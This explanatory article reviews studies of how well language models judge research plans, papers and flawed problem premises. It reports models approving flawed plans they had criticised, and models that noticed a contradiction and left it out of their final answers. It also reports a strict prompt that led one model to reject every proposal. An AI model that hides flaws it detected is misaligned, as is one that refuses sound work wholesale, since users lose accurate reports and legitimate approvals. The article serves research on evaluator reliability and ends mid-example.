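# Reliability of language models as evaluators of research ideas and experimental claims

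## What does it mean for a language model to evaluate research, and how is that measured?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more. Scientists have used these models for some years to polish prose and write code. They now also ask them whether a research plan is good, whether somebody has already carried it out, or whether a paper contains a mistake. An *evaluator* is a model used to make such judgments, alone or as part of a larger system.

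People want language models to evaluate research partly because human reviewing is laborious. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) used 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers to decide on 13,763 papers. The other reason is research agents, which are systems that use language models to think up experiments and run them with little human help. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these agents propose experiments faster than anyone can carry them out. Something has to choose among the proposals, and another language model is the obvious candidate.

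### The kinds of judgment

A research project moves from an idea to a plan, experiments, and finally a paper, and people ask language models to judge quite different things at each stage.

At the idea stage, evaluators usually assess *novelty*. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) defines this narrowly, as whether anyone has already studied a given research question.

A *research proposal* is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, before any results exist. It can be judged on *soundness*, which is whether the experiments can support the conclusion that the researchers want to draw. Suppose a team wants to show that a tutoring program raises exam marks by comparing pupils who volunteer for it with pupils who don't. The volunteers were probably keener to begin with, so the comparison can't show what the program did. The plan is unsound, even if the program is new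 and important. Conferences also separate soundness from novelty and importance when they review finished papers. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, has reviewers rate soundness, significance and novelty separately, and NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, puts soundness under "Quality".

*Likely success* is also judged before the experiment, but it is separate from the soundness of the plan, because a sound plan can test an idea that doesn't work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), the evaluator sees two competing ideas and predicts which will score better on a set of standard tests. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) describes a harder version, in which five models had to predict the score itself for 288 ideas.

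Once the experiments are written up in a paper, evaluators can check it for *errors*, such as a miscalculation, a conclusion that contradicts a table, or a citation that doesn't support the claim. Finally, evaluators judge *overall merit* when deciding whether to publish or fund research. This judgment combines all of the above with importance and clarity.

An idea's novelty, the quality of the argument for it and its success in practice often don't go together. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) starts from the observation that an idea can be novel and well argued and still fail in practice. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a set of seven research competitions in which ratings of a method's novelty had almost no relation to how well the method worked (a rank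 correlation of −0.06). An evaluator that is good at one of these judgments may therefore be useless at another.

### Four yardsticks

Checking an evaluator's judgment requires knowing the right answer, which is rarely available in research. Experimenters have four substitutes for it.

One way to test an evaluator against a known answer is to insert a flaw into a real paper and check whether the evaluator's report mentions it. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), one such *planted error* changes a statement that the training and test data do not overlap into a statement that the authors trained and tested on the same data. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers at three levels of severity, from a flipped sign on a minor term to percentages that add up to more than 100. They also kept a *clean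 copy* of each paper, without planted errors, to see what the evaluators would criticise in the unaltered text.

When experimenters plant errors in a paper, they know exactly what is wrong and where, but they also decide how hard the errors are to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The first batch was so basic that the test was useless, and it became difficult only when the experimenters began deleting key clauses as well as inserting mistakes. Natural errors may be harder still. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested their own reviewing system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, on both kinds. Given four attempts per paper, it caught more than 70% of the planted contradictions that undermined a paper's main claims. It found 16% or 26% of the real errors that had led authors to withdraw their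 papers, depending on how closely its complaint had to match the author's explanation.

Some of that gap has causes other than the planting. The withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning, and some withdrawal notes were too vague to match against anything. But human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 planted contradictions did not fit coherently with the surrounding sentences. That mismatch is a clue to the planted error, and an honest mistake would not produce it.

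Using errors that authors have admitted avoids this problem, but a list of such errors is never complete. Zhang and colleagues describe a collection of 91 such errors in 83 papers, scored so that any finding not on the list counts against the model. Experts who reviewed individual cases found a real mistake in the units that was missing from the list. Tests based on known errors, whether planted or natural, also don't measure how well a model judges novelty or importance. Zubeldia and colleagues leave both out of their test because neither has a clear right answer.

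Human reviewers' scores cover everything, and conferences produce tens of thousands of them, but they are noisy. NeurIPS measured this noise in 2021 by assigning each of 882 papers to two committees without telling them. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 23% of the papers. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have led to disagreement on 35%. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, and the committees' average scores correlated at about 0.58. A smaller experiment in 2014 had similar results.

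A model that matched a committee's decisions on 77% of papers would have done as well as a second human committee, but so would a program that rejected every paper, because the committees accepted only 22.7% of them. Reviewers' scores are also a flawed answer key for testing how well a model evaluates proposals, because the reviewers have read the whole paper, including the results, and the model has not. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this mismatch in *SoundnessBench*, which tests proposal screening.

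A third way to measure a model's judgment is to compare it with expert preferences, collected by showing researchers two proposals and asking which is better. Experts disagree here as well. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected preferences over AI safety proposals and estimated agreement between experts at 53%, barely above chance. Agreement reached 77% only after the experts had discussed their differences and the experimenters had removed the closer and less confident calls. This filtering makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it also removes the cases where a second opinion would be most useful.

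The remaining way to evaluate an idea is to carry it out and measure the result. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each had three months to carry out an idea that someone else had proposed. They spent 103 hours each on average, or about 4,400 hours in total. This made it possible to compare reviewers' scores from before and after the work was done, and in most cases the two correlated only weakly. The later scores also came from reviewers, so they still contain some of the noise of the previous yardstick. Where a computer can measure the result, the method takes machine time instead. The 2,653 experiments that Wang and colleagues used as their answer key took 171,862 hours on H100 chips, the processors on which many labs train their models, or about 65 hours per experiment.

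An outcome also applies only to the set-up that produced it. In the same data, variants of a training algorithm named Muon had mostly improved models elsewhere, but one variant worsened results in a set-up whose starting recipe already used Muon. Outcomes are a poor guide to whether a study is sound, since the badly designed tutoring study might well report a large rise in marks.

### Counting the mistakes

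A hypothetical lab has five sound research proposals and five flawed ones. Its evaluator approves four of the sound proposals and three of the flawed ones. The flawed proposals it approved are *false approvals*, and the false approval rate is 60% (three of five). The sound proposal it rejected is a *false rejection*, and the false rejection rate is 20% (one of five).

The lab carries out one of the sound proposals and writes a paper. A colleague plants four errors in one copy and leaves another copy clean. The evaluator reports three of the four, so its *detection rate* is 75%. On the clean copy it makes five criticisms. Four are fair, and the fifth is a *false alarm* because it describes an error that is not there.

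In this literature, "false positive" can mean either of two opposite errors. Ho and colleagues treat "sound" as the positive answer, so their false positive is an approval of something unsound. Zubeldia and colleagues treat a complaint as the positive, so their false positive is an unwarranted complaint. A high false positive rate therefore calls for a stricter evaluator in the first case and a less critical one in the second.

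The denominators also differ. Ho and colleagues divide by the number of flawed proposals. Zubeldia and colleagues divide by the number of complaints on clean copies, which would make the invented evaluator's rate one in five. This second rate can rise even when false alarms fall. With a longer, more detailed prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 raised 9 false alarms on their machine-learning papers instead of 12, but its rate rose from 9% to 13% because its total complaints fell from 131 to 69.

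Detection rates are themselves uncertain because they depend on a judgment about whether a rambling review found the planted error. Researchers usually use another language model to make that judgment. Teo and colleagues used OpenAI's o3, which recognized 86.8% of the cases in which their system had correctly caught the contradiction, so the resulting detection rates are probably a little too low.

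### Discrimination and threshold

Suppose a lab has wasted money on flawed proposals, so it tells its evaluator to be stricter, and false approvals fall. That drop alone doesn't show whether the evaluator has become better at judging proposals.

Suppose a language model rates the overall strength of each proposal and approves every proposal rated above some *threshold*. Sound proposals get higher ratings on average, but the ratings of sound and flawed proposals overlap. *Discrimination* is how well the ratings separate the two groups, wherever the threshold is set. The threshold determines how much doubt is enough to reject a proposal. Moving it changes every count in the previous section but doesn't change the overlap.

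Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, has a standard measure of discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(share of sound work approved) − z(share of flawed work approved)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A d′ of zero means that the evaluator approves flawed work as readily as sound work. (Textbooks call the second share the "false-alarm rate". With approval as the positive answer, it is the rate of false approvals.)

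Three invented evaluators show how it works:

| Evaluator | Sound work approved | Flawed work approved | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 60% | 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 |
| Strict | 40% | 10% | −0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.03 |
| Discerning | 90% | 20% | 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12 |

The lenient evaluator has an *optimism bias*: it approves flawed work far more often than it rejects sound work. The strict evaluator cuts false approvals from 60% to 10% but raises false rejections from 10% to 60%, which leaves d′ unchanged. Shown one sound and one flawed proposal side by side, either evaluator would pick the sound one about 77% of the time. Only the discerning evaluator is better at telling sound work from flawed work.

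Accuracy depends on an evaluator's threshold for judging work sound, as well as on how well it discriminates between sound and flawed work. When half the work is sound and half is flawed, the lenient and strict evaluators are both right 65% of the time. An evaluator with a threshold halfway between theirs would be right about 70% of the time, even though it discriminates no better.

The threshold still matters. If only 20 of 100 proposals are sound, the lenient evaluator passes 18 of them along with 48 flawed ones, while the strict one passes 8 sound and 8 flawed. A lab with expensive experiments might prefer the strict evaluator, even though it rejects 12 sound proposals, but a lab with cheap experiments would be much better off with the lenient one.

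The formula assumes that the evaluator's impressions of sound work and of flawed work are equally spread out. It cannot be used for an evaluator that approves everything or nothing, because z of 0% or 100% is infinite.

Real models differ in this way. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compared two small models on a test of when to use a software tool. Their accuracies, averaged over the cases that called for the tool and those that didn't, were 0.65 and 0.64. But one hardly ever used the tool, even when it should have, while the other used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. The researchers shifted the threshold without significantly changing discrimination, both by intervening in models' internal activity and, separately, by retraining. By contrast, Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found over 168,000 trials of factual questions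 that changing the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's answers, moved discrimination and threshold together.

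## Can models reject a flawed research plan before it is run?

Models usually don't reject a flawed research plan when simply asked whether it is sound. Ho and colleagues asked 12 models whether 1,099 machine-learning proposals were sound. On average, the models approved 74% of the proposals that expert reviewers had marked as unsound. A stricter prompt reduced that to 20%, but the models then also rejected almost two-thirds of the sound proposals.

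Some of the "flawed" plans may have looked good before anyone had seen the results, so it is harder to tell how much of the failure to reject them is due to the models.

### From papers back to plans

SoundnessBench draws on public submissions and reviews from ICLR, where reviewers score each paper's soundness out of 4, separately from their overall rating. Ho and colleagues began with 35,209 submissions from 2022 to 2026 and 137,940 reviews. They removed papers that the conference had rejected without review, papers whose reviewers had little confidence in their assessments, and papers whose reviewers disagreed about soundness. They labeled the remaining papers sound if their average soundness score was 3 or more and flawed if it was 2 or less, and dropped those in between.

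That makes the labels more trustworthy but the test easier than real screening. Many real proposals are middling, and SoundnessBench contains only those that reviewers clearly liked or disliked.

Next, to remove the results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted only the hypothesis and the planned experiments from each paper, including the data, comparisons and measures of success. It kept the paper's own wording where it could and left out numbers, outcomes and phrases such as "we show". To check for invented details, GPT-5.4 split each extract into single claims and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared them with passages from the paper. About two-thirds of the extracts passed, meaning that at least 70% of their claims were supported. The final set has 641 sound proposals and 458 flawed ones.

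One of the flawed proposals, from 2023, was to use the absolute value, which turns −3 into 3, as an activation function. Activation functions are the simple formulas that neural networks apply to numbers passing through them. The hypothesis was that the absolute value would suit image generation. The plan was to train small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which almost any method does well, and to compare the generated images by eye. The proposal's average soundness score was 1.0, the lowest possible.

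The reviewers gave a score of 3.25 to a sound 2025 proposal that made a mathematical claim about when the parameters of a certain statistical model can be recovered from data. The plan was to generate data from known parameters, estimate them from larger and larger samples, and repeat this 100 times. If the claim were false, an experiment like this could reveal the error.

### The standard prompt and the strict prompt

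The 12 models date from 2024 to early 2026. Under the standard prompt, each model acted as an expert reviewer, wrote a step-by-step justification, and then classified the proposal as "low" or "high". The prompt described a "high" proposal as having a clear hypothesis and controlled experiments, and a "low" one as vague, lacking controls, or fundamentally flawed.

On average, the models approved 91.8% of sound proposals and 74.0% of flawed ones. Nine of the 12 approved more than 70% of the flawed proposals. Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B was the most lenient, approving nearly all proposals, including 98% of the flawed ones. GPT-5.4 was the strictest, approving 35% of flawed proposals and 75% of sound ones.

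Models show the same optimism bias when they check other kinds of work. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes models that recognised over 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. A majority vote among several models helped only marginally, as one would expect if they share the same bias.

Ho and colleagues tried to correct models' leniency with a stricter prompt, which they call the aggressive prompt. It told the model to act as a demanding senior reviewer, choose "low" unless the evidence of rigor was clear, and treat missing or ambiguous information as a reason to reject. False approvals fell to 19.9%, but only about 36% of the sound proposals still passed. GPT-5.4, which had been the best-balanced of the 12 models, rejected all 1,099 proposals.

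Ho and colleagues do not report d′, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, but their approval rates are enough to calculate it. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the calculation is:

Standard prompt: d′ = z(97.2%) − z(71.8%) = 1.91 − 0.58 = 1.33

Strict prompt: d′ = z(66.4%) − z(27.8%) = 0.42 − (−0.59) = 1.01

Here are the same sums for six of the models:

| Model | Standard: sound / flawed approved | d′ | Strict: sound / flawed approved | d′ |
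|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% / 71.8% | 1.33 | 66.4% / 27.8% | 1.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.8% / 62.8% | 1.30 | 18.8% / 5.6% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.1% / 80.3% | 1.22 | 60.4% / 23.6% | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6% / 35.4% | 1.04 | 0% / 0% | undefined |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 99.4% / 98.0% | 0.46 | 76.1% / 60.7% | 0.44 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 84.6% / 86.2% | −0.07 | 45.8% / 49.8% | −0.10 |

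The strict prompt changed the models' threshold for rejecting a plan, but these results don't suggest that it helped them tell sound plans from flawed ones. For two of the 12 models, d′ cannot be calculated under the strict prompt because they rejected every flawed plan. Of the other ten, only Qwen3.5-122B had a higher d′ under the strict prompt, and the increase was slight (0.69 to 0.74).

The drop for Opus is uncertain too. Under the standard prompt it rejected only about 18 sound plans, so a few different verdicts would change its d′ noticeably. The formula's assumption of equal spread may also fail here. If it does, d′ can change with the threshold even when the model's ability to tell sound plans from flawed ones stays the same.

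The strict prompt raised Opus's summary score in SoundnessBench, but this does not by itself show that Opus improved. The score, *Macro F1*, runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of two F1 scores, one for flawed plans and one for sound plans. The F1 score for flawed plans is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed plans that the model rejected and the share of its rejections that were of flawed plans, so it is low if either share is low. The F1 score for sound plans is calculated the same way from the model's approvals.

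The strict prompt raised Opus's Macro F1 from about 60 to about 69. Under the standard prompt, Opus rejected so few plans that its F1 for flawed ones was only 43. The strict prompt raised that to 66, while its F1 for sound plans fell from 78 to 71. Macro F1 favours a balanced threshold for rejecting plans, and Opus had moved towards one. This is an improvement for a lab that wants balanced errors, but Opus did not get better at telling flawed plans from sound ones.

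GPT-5.4 also ranks first by macro F1 under the standard prompt, scoring about 70, but by d′ it ranks below both Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash. Its default threshold happened to suit the test, and it lost that advantage when the prompt changed.

### Hindsight in the labels

A reviewer who has seen disappointing results may rate an experiment as less sound, even if it looked reasonable beforehand. Some defects also become apparent only when a paper reports exactly what its authors did. If nothing in a plan reveals the problem, a model that approves it has not made an avoidable mistake.

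To test this, Ho and colleagues had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, without seeing the results. The researchers were harsher than the reviewers, calling 241 of the plans unsound against the reviewers' 208. The two sets of labels matched on 260 plans (80%).

The models' false approval rate was 64.8% when measured against the researchers' labels. On the 260 plans where researchers and reviewers agreed, the rate was 63%, and the models approved 92% of the sound plans. Hindsight and noise in the labels may therefore explain some of the original 74%, but most of the optimism bias remains when the judges see only the plan.

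Some of the strict prompt's "false" rejections may have been fair, since the researchers also rejected 50 of the 119 plans that the reviewers had called sound. Ho and colleagues tested this possibility on the sound papers that ICLR had picked for a talk or a spotlight. The strict prompt still rejected 61% of those, compared with 64% of all sound papers. This test is weak because the conference chose the papers after seeing their results. The 260 plans on which the reviewers and researchers agreed are better evidence, and they show that the prompt was too strict. It approved only 33% of the plans that both groups considered sound.

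However, only one researcher judged each plan, so it is unknown how often a second would have agreed. The experts in *TASTE* often disagreed. Without several independent judgments per plan, SoundnessBench does not establish how well a competent person could judge the plans from the same text.

The researchers' 327 judgments allow a rough comparison with the models. Scored against the reviewers' labels, as the models were, the researchers approved 17 of the 208 flawed plans (8%) and 69 of the 119 sound ones (58%). That gives a d′ of about 1.6, compared with 1.33 for Opus under the standard prompt. The gap could be chance, and the researchers saw a smaller and different mix of plans. They may have been only a little better than the best model at telling sound plans from flawed ones, and much less willing to approve. If so, the reviewers had some objections that nobody could work out from the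 plan alone.

In a smaller audit, two people checked a sample of 60 proposals against the original papers, and 84.6% of their completed checks supported the label. Even if the remaining 15% or so of "flawed" plans were actually sound and the models approved all of them, the false approval rate on the rest would be about 69%.

### What doesn't explain the bias

The models may have seen the papers or their reviews during training, which probably does not explain why they approved too many flawed proposals, since it should have helped them spot the flaws. Models trained before the ICLR 2026 submissions appeared approved 77% of that year's flawed proposals, slightly more than their 74% across all years. Masking method names, which might have identified a paper, changed the results by about one percentage point.

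Ho and colleagues found that, under the standard prompt, a Qwen3.5 model approved about 81% of flawed plans both before and after *instruction tuning*. Most models go through this step after learning from a mass of text, and it teaches them to follow requests and be helpful. This model's leniency therefore did not start with training it to be agreeable. It may come from the text the model first learned from, since published papers are full of people explaining why their experiments are good, but nobody has tested that.

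Within the same family, the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), approved 69% of flawed plans, and a version with 35 billion approved 81%. Ho and colleagues conclude that larger models become more permissive. This was true up to 35 billion parameters, but the largest model, with 122 billion, approved 73%.

But approvals of sound plans also rose, from 72% at the smallest size to 93% at 35 billion parameters. The smallest model could hardly tell sound plans from flawed ones (d′ = 0.08), while the 35-billion and 122-billion models reached d′ values of about 0.6 and 0.7. The larger models were considerably better at the task, but their lenient threshold for approval hid the improvement.

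The weakest models did worse than a simple rule that classified proposals by length alone, with a cut-off halfway between the average lengths of sound and flawed ones. The rule approved 63% of sound proposals and 42% of flawed ones, for a d′ of about 0.55. LLaMA-3.3-70B and Kimi-Linear-48B both scored lower, although the rule had an advantage because its cut-off was set using the labels.

Perhaps the models needed to read the relevant literature first. The ScholarEval system picks out the methods in a proposal, searches for earlier work on each, summarises the evidence, scores each method's soundness from 0 to 10 and averages the scores. Ho and colleagues tried several pass marks on 350 proposals for which ScholarEval could score every method. With a pass mark of 6 it approved everything, and with 7 it rejected fewer than 3% of the flawed plans. A pass mark of 8 gave the best balance, but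 it approved 66% of flawed plans as well as 73% of sound ones.

On the same proposals, ScholarEval's Macro F1 of 54 beat both the standard prompt (about 48) and the strict prompt (45). Ho and colleagues describe it as a modestly better classifier, which seems generous. ScholarEval approved 73% of the sound plans and 66% of the flawed ones, a d′ of only about 0.2, while the standard and strict prompts managed about 0.6 and 0.7. These figures are rough because the sample included just 103 flawed plans, but they suggest that the literature search made it easier to set a sensible threshold on the scores without making them better at separating good plans from bad.

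### Gross flaws and ordinary ones

Models can reject a plan that looks like research but would not test its hypothesis. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and replaced the names of their datasets and measures with ones from a different field, leaving the hypotheses unchanged. For example, a plan to clean up noisy speech recordings might now propose testing the method on satellite photographs. GPT-5.4 approved 77 of the original proposals and one of the altered versions.

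This model was the strictest of the 12 under the standard prompt, and the swap left an obvious mismatch between hypothesis and experiment. A weak plan from a real research team is rarely so incoherent. It uses a suitable dataset and compares the new method with several others, and its problem may be one missing comparison.

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested cases between these extremes. The team, from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, reconstructed experiment plans from highly rated machine-learning papers and had a language model plant one flaw in a copy of each. The flaw might give one method more tuning than the method it was compared with, or let a method use test data that should have been withheld. Half of the edits changed 2% or less of a plan, which was typically about 1,050 words long. Automated checks required that the flaw be detectable without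 the original paper, which greatly reduces the hindsight problem in SoundnessBench.

The evaluator saw the original and the altered plan together and had to pick the sounder one. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and got credit only if it was right both times, so guessing would score 25%. Opus 4.6 scored 43% on the 1,858 pairs. Anthropic's newer Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest.

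Those scores probably understate how often the models would catch a flaw of this kind, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models found easy. The answer key is also imperfect. The team estimates that 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw, based on a check by people with graduate training in machine learning. In most of the disputed cases, the checkers agreed that the edit had changed the method but thought the new version might be a legitimate alternative.

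But a lab screening proposals doesn't have a correct version of each plan to compare with the flawed one. When Ebadian and colleagues had models rate each plan alone, from 0 to 100, every model did worse than when it saw the two plans side by side. Opus 5 rated the original above the altered copy in 68.8% of 1,000 pairs, where guessing would score 50%. In the side-by-side test, with each order counted separately, the best models were right 86% to 88% of the time. Even 68.8% overstates screening ability, because the plans in each pair share a topic and most of their design, so those can't affect which plan is rated higher, as they could among unrelated proposals.

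The ratings also suggest that SoundnessBench's findings are less dated than the models it tested. Opus 5 is far better than Opus 4.6 at comparing two plans, but when it rated plans one at a time, it was only about one percentage point ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the 12 models tested in SoundnessBench, where it approved 74% of the flawed proposals.

### Noticing a flaw and still approving

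Evaluators sometimes identify the problem with a plan and pass it anyway. MUTUD, a flawed proposal in SoundnessBench, proposed a speech system that would learn from sound and video together but need only one of them in use. The proposal predicted that this system would beat systems trained on sound alone and take less computation than systems that use both, but none of its listed measures covered computation.

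GPT-5.4's response pointed this out and called the omission "important because computational efficiency is part of the claimed contribution". It also listed missing comparisons and the lack of any statistical testing. It still approved the plan, finding "no obvious fundamental flaws" after weighing these problems against the standard datasets, sensible baselines and variety of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 also raised the missing measurements, but suggested that the plan might cover them implicitly.

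This way of judging lets a plan's strengths make up for its flaws, but a single flaw is often enough to make a plan unsound. Three well-chosen datasets, for example, cannot make up for the absence of the one measurement that the claim depends on. Ho and colleagues hypothesize, from a few examples, that models give too much weight to familiar benchmarks and comparisons. Their breakdown by field loosely fits this hypothesis. False approvals were most common, at 89%, in applications to vision, audio and language, which have many standard benchmarks, and least common, at about 50%, in applications to neuroscience and cognitive science.

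Ebadian and colleagues found much the same thing when they read the models' reasoning on pairs where the models had chosen the flawed plan. The models often named the flaw and then excused it as common practice or accepted the plan's own justification for it. In other cases, they mistook detail for rigor. In one response, the model acknowledged that the altered plan leaked information to the method under test, but preferred that plan because it disclosed the leak.

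Some of the best evidence comes from pairs of plans that a model judged correctly in one order and incorrectly in the other. For the more capable models, the reasoning behind the correct answer identified the planted flaw in over 86% of these cases. These models could usually recognise the flaw, but they still chose the flawed plan when the order was swapped.

Other flaws are harder to notice because no single sentence contains them. Another proposal in SoundnessBench described FreeLM, a language model meant to handle many tasks without separate training for each. The plan compared it with GPT-3, which would attempt the tasks without training on them, after seeing at most a few examples. But FreeLM's training data included examples of those tasks or similar ones, and the ICLR reviewers objected that this made the comparison unfair.

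Unlike a swapped dataset, this flaw has to be inferred, but a careful reader could have done so by comparing two experiments in the plan. The first tests FreeLM on seven sets of tasks. A later one removes two of those seven from its training data to see how it performs without them, so the training data must originally have included them. Gemini 3.1 Pro praised the later experiment as a rigorous test and missed what it implied about the first. GPT-5.4 raised concerns about fairness, mostly because the models differed so much in size, but still approved the plan.

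The standard prompt may also encourage approval. It offers only two categories and lists "fundamental flaws" as one mark of the lower one, but many weak plans fall between the two. According to GPT-5.4's response on FreeLM, the plan was "closer to 'high' than 'low'" given only two options. The prompt also describes the categories as weak and strong "scientific contribution", which may lead the model to reward an interesting idea instead of checking the experiment.

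Ebadian and colleagues changed the question on 896 of their harder pairs. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both did better when told that one of the two plans contained a flaw and asked which one, and better still when told the type of flaw. Many of the original errors therefore did not come from missing knowledge.

A lab can't use this hint directly, because it doesn't know which of its plans are flawed. In the experiment, one plan in every pair was altered, so the hint was always true. Telling a model to expect a flaw in every proposal would be much like using the strict prompt, and the model would reject sound plans as well.

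In another variation, the researchers gave the model separate reviews of the two plans, with the problems sorted by severity, before it made its choice. This improved the results without any hint that one plan had been tampered with, and Opus 4.7 gained more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. This variation looks more useful for screening because a lab could write such a review for every proposal it receives, but whether the gain would survive without a second plan for comparison is unknown. When the researchers tried to improve the ratings of single plans by giving the model a scoring guide written for each one, the gap remained.

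## Why do models accept a weak premise without comment?

In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) gave a small language model an arithmetic problem in which someone named Jones has 14 of something, with no price given. When asked "Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?", the model replied that it couldn't tell, because the problem contained no financial information. When the question instead began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42, without mentioning that the problem itself gave no price.

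A *premise* is something that a question, plan or claim takes for granted, like the $3 here. The answer of 42 is defensible, as Madiraju acknowledges, because the person asking may be entitled to supply a price. The answer would be worse if the price were false or came from a faulty search result or another program. Researchers who ask a model to plan an analysis don't usually ask it to check first whether their question makes sense, so they depend on the model to object without being asked.

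### Objecting when asked and unasked

Models are much better at recognising a bad premise when somebody asks them to look for one than at objecting to it while they do something else. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, measured the gap in 15 models of the time. They used GPT-4.1 to plant flaws in 1,200 maths problems, from school arithmetic to competition questions. One problem, for example, says that 10% of a library's books are in German and later that 20% are. Each model saw every flawed problem twice, once on its own and once with an instruction to check the premises. Five of the models show the range:

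| Model | Reported the flaw unasked | Reported it when told to check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, found a similar gap on science questions. They built a benchmark, FaultyScience, from questions with natural mistakes that they collected from about 100 students. Its test set has 1,000 questions from eight disciplines, and two annotators independently judged each one impossible to answer as written.

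One flawed question that could easily come up in machine-learning research asks for the F1 score of a classifier tested on equal numbers of positive and negative cases. The question gives its accuracy as 95%, its precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) as 90% and its recall (the share of positive cases it finds) as 85%. Those figures can't all be true, because that precision and recall would give an accuracy of about 88%. GPT-4 applied the formula and answered 0.874. When asked whether the question had a problem, it identified the inconsistency.

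The main comparison used GPT-4, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-72B and Mixtral-8x7B, all of them old by March 2026. Without a hint, they objected to 10–35% of the flawed questions. Adding a sentence that invited them to say what prevented a valid answer raised this to 25–49%. When the prompt asked only whether the question had an issue, they recognised 75–95% of the flawed ones.

That last range may overstate how well the models detect flaws. Every question was flawed, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100%. Li and colleagues gave credit only when a model identified the actual flaw, but they never added the checking instruction to sound problems, so their results don't show how many false alarms it would cause. Asking about flaws may partly just lower the models' threshold for objecting, as with the strict prompt in SoundnessBench.

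Ahn and colleagues also read 646 pairs of GPT-4 responses in which the model recognised a question's flaw when asked about it, but answered the question anyway when not asked. In about 35% of the pairs, it did the arithmetic without considering whether the numbers were possible. In one question, Jake draws 561 club cards from a combined deck that contains 543, then returns 111. GPT-4 calculated that 93 were left.

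In about 25% of the pairs, GPT-4 answered only the part of the question that made sense. One question equated quenching with tempering, which are different heat treatments for metal, and asked how enthalpy applies to metalworking. GPT-4 wrote a paragraph about enthalpy without mentioning the mistake. This could be especially harmful in research, where a bad assumption usually comes with many reasonable things to discuss.

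### Noticing the flaw and answering anyway

A model can detect a contradiction in a problem and leave it out of its final answer. Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, a problem about a skein of yarn 364 yards long. The problem gives the amount Mariah used as both a quarter of a skein and 182 yards, which is half a skein. R1 returned to the contradiction repeatedly in its reasoning, then discarded the quarter figure. Its final answer gave a total without mentioning the contradiction.

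The length of R1's responses suggests that this was common. On the easiest problems, R1 averaged 956 tokens (words or pieces of words) when the problem was sound and 2,590 when it was flawed. When it was instructed to check the premises, it averaged only 1,014 tokens on the flawed problems. R1 seems to have spent much of the extra length trying to make sense of the problem, and the instruction allowed it to report the flaw and stop sooner.

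In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) looked for knowledge that a model has but does not state. They gave Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, falsehoods about 25 facts, each worded in five ways. When the prompt took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, Minerva accepted it for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, Minerva accepted it for between one and four.

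The researchers then took 25 responses in which Minerva had repeated the falsehood even though they could detect the correct word in its internal activity. When they removed the part of that activity associated with the false word while the model was writing, Minerva gave the correct answer in 11 of the 25 cases. Removing a random part of the same size never helped. The correct answer was evidently available to the model in those 11 cases. However, the experiment used a single small model, and the intervention failed in the other 14 cases.

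The best evidence for recent models comes from Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*. In late September 2026, they tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair has a valid problem and a flawed copy, in which one changed figure or assumption makes the situation physically impossible. Two independent calculations confirmed each flaw. In one pair, a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, but in the flawed copy a gauge shows that the end has moved down by 2.84 mm.

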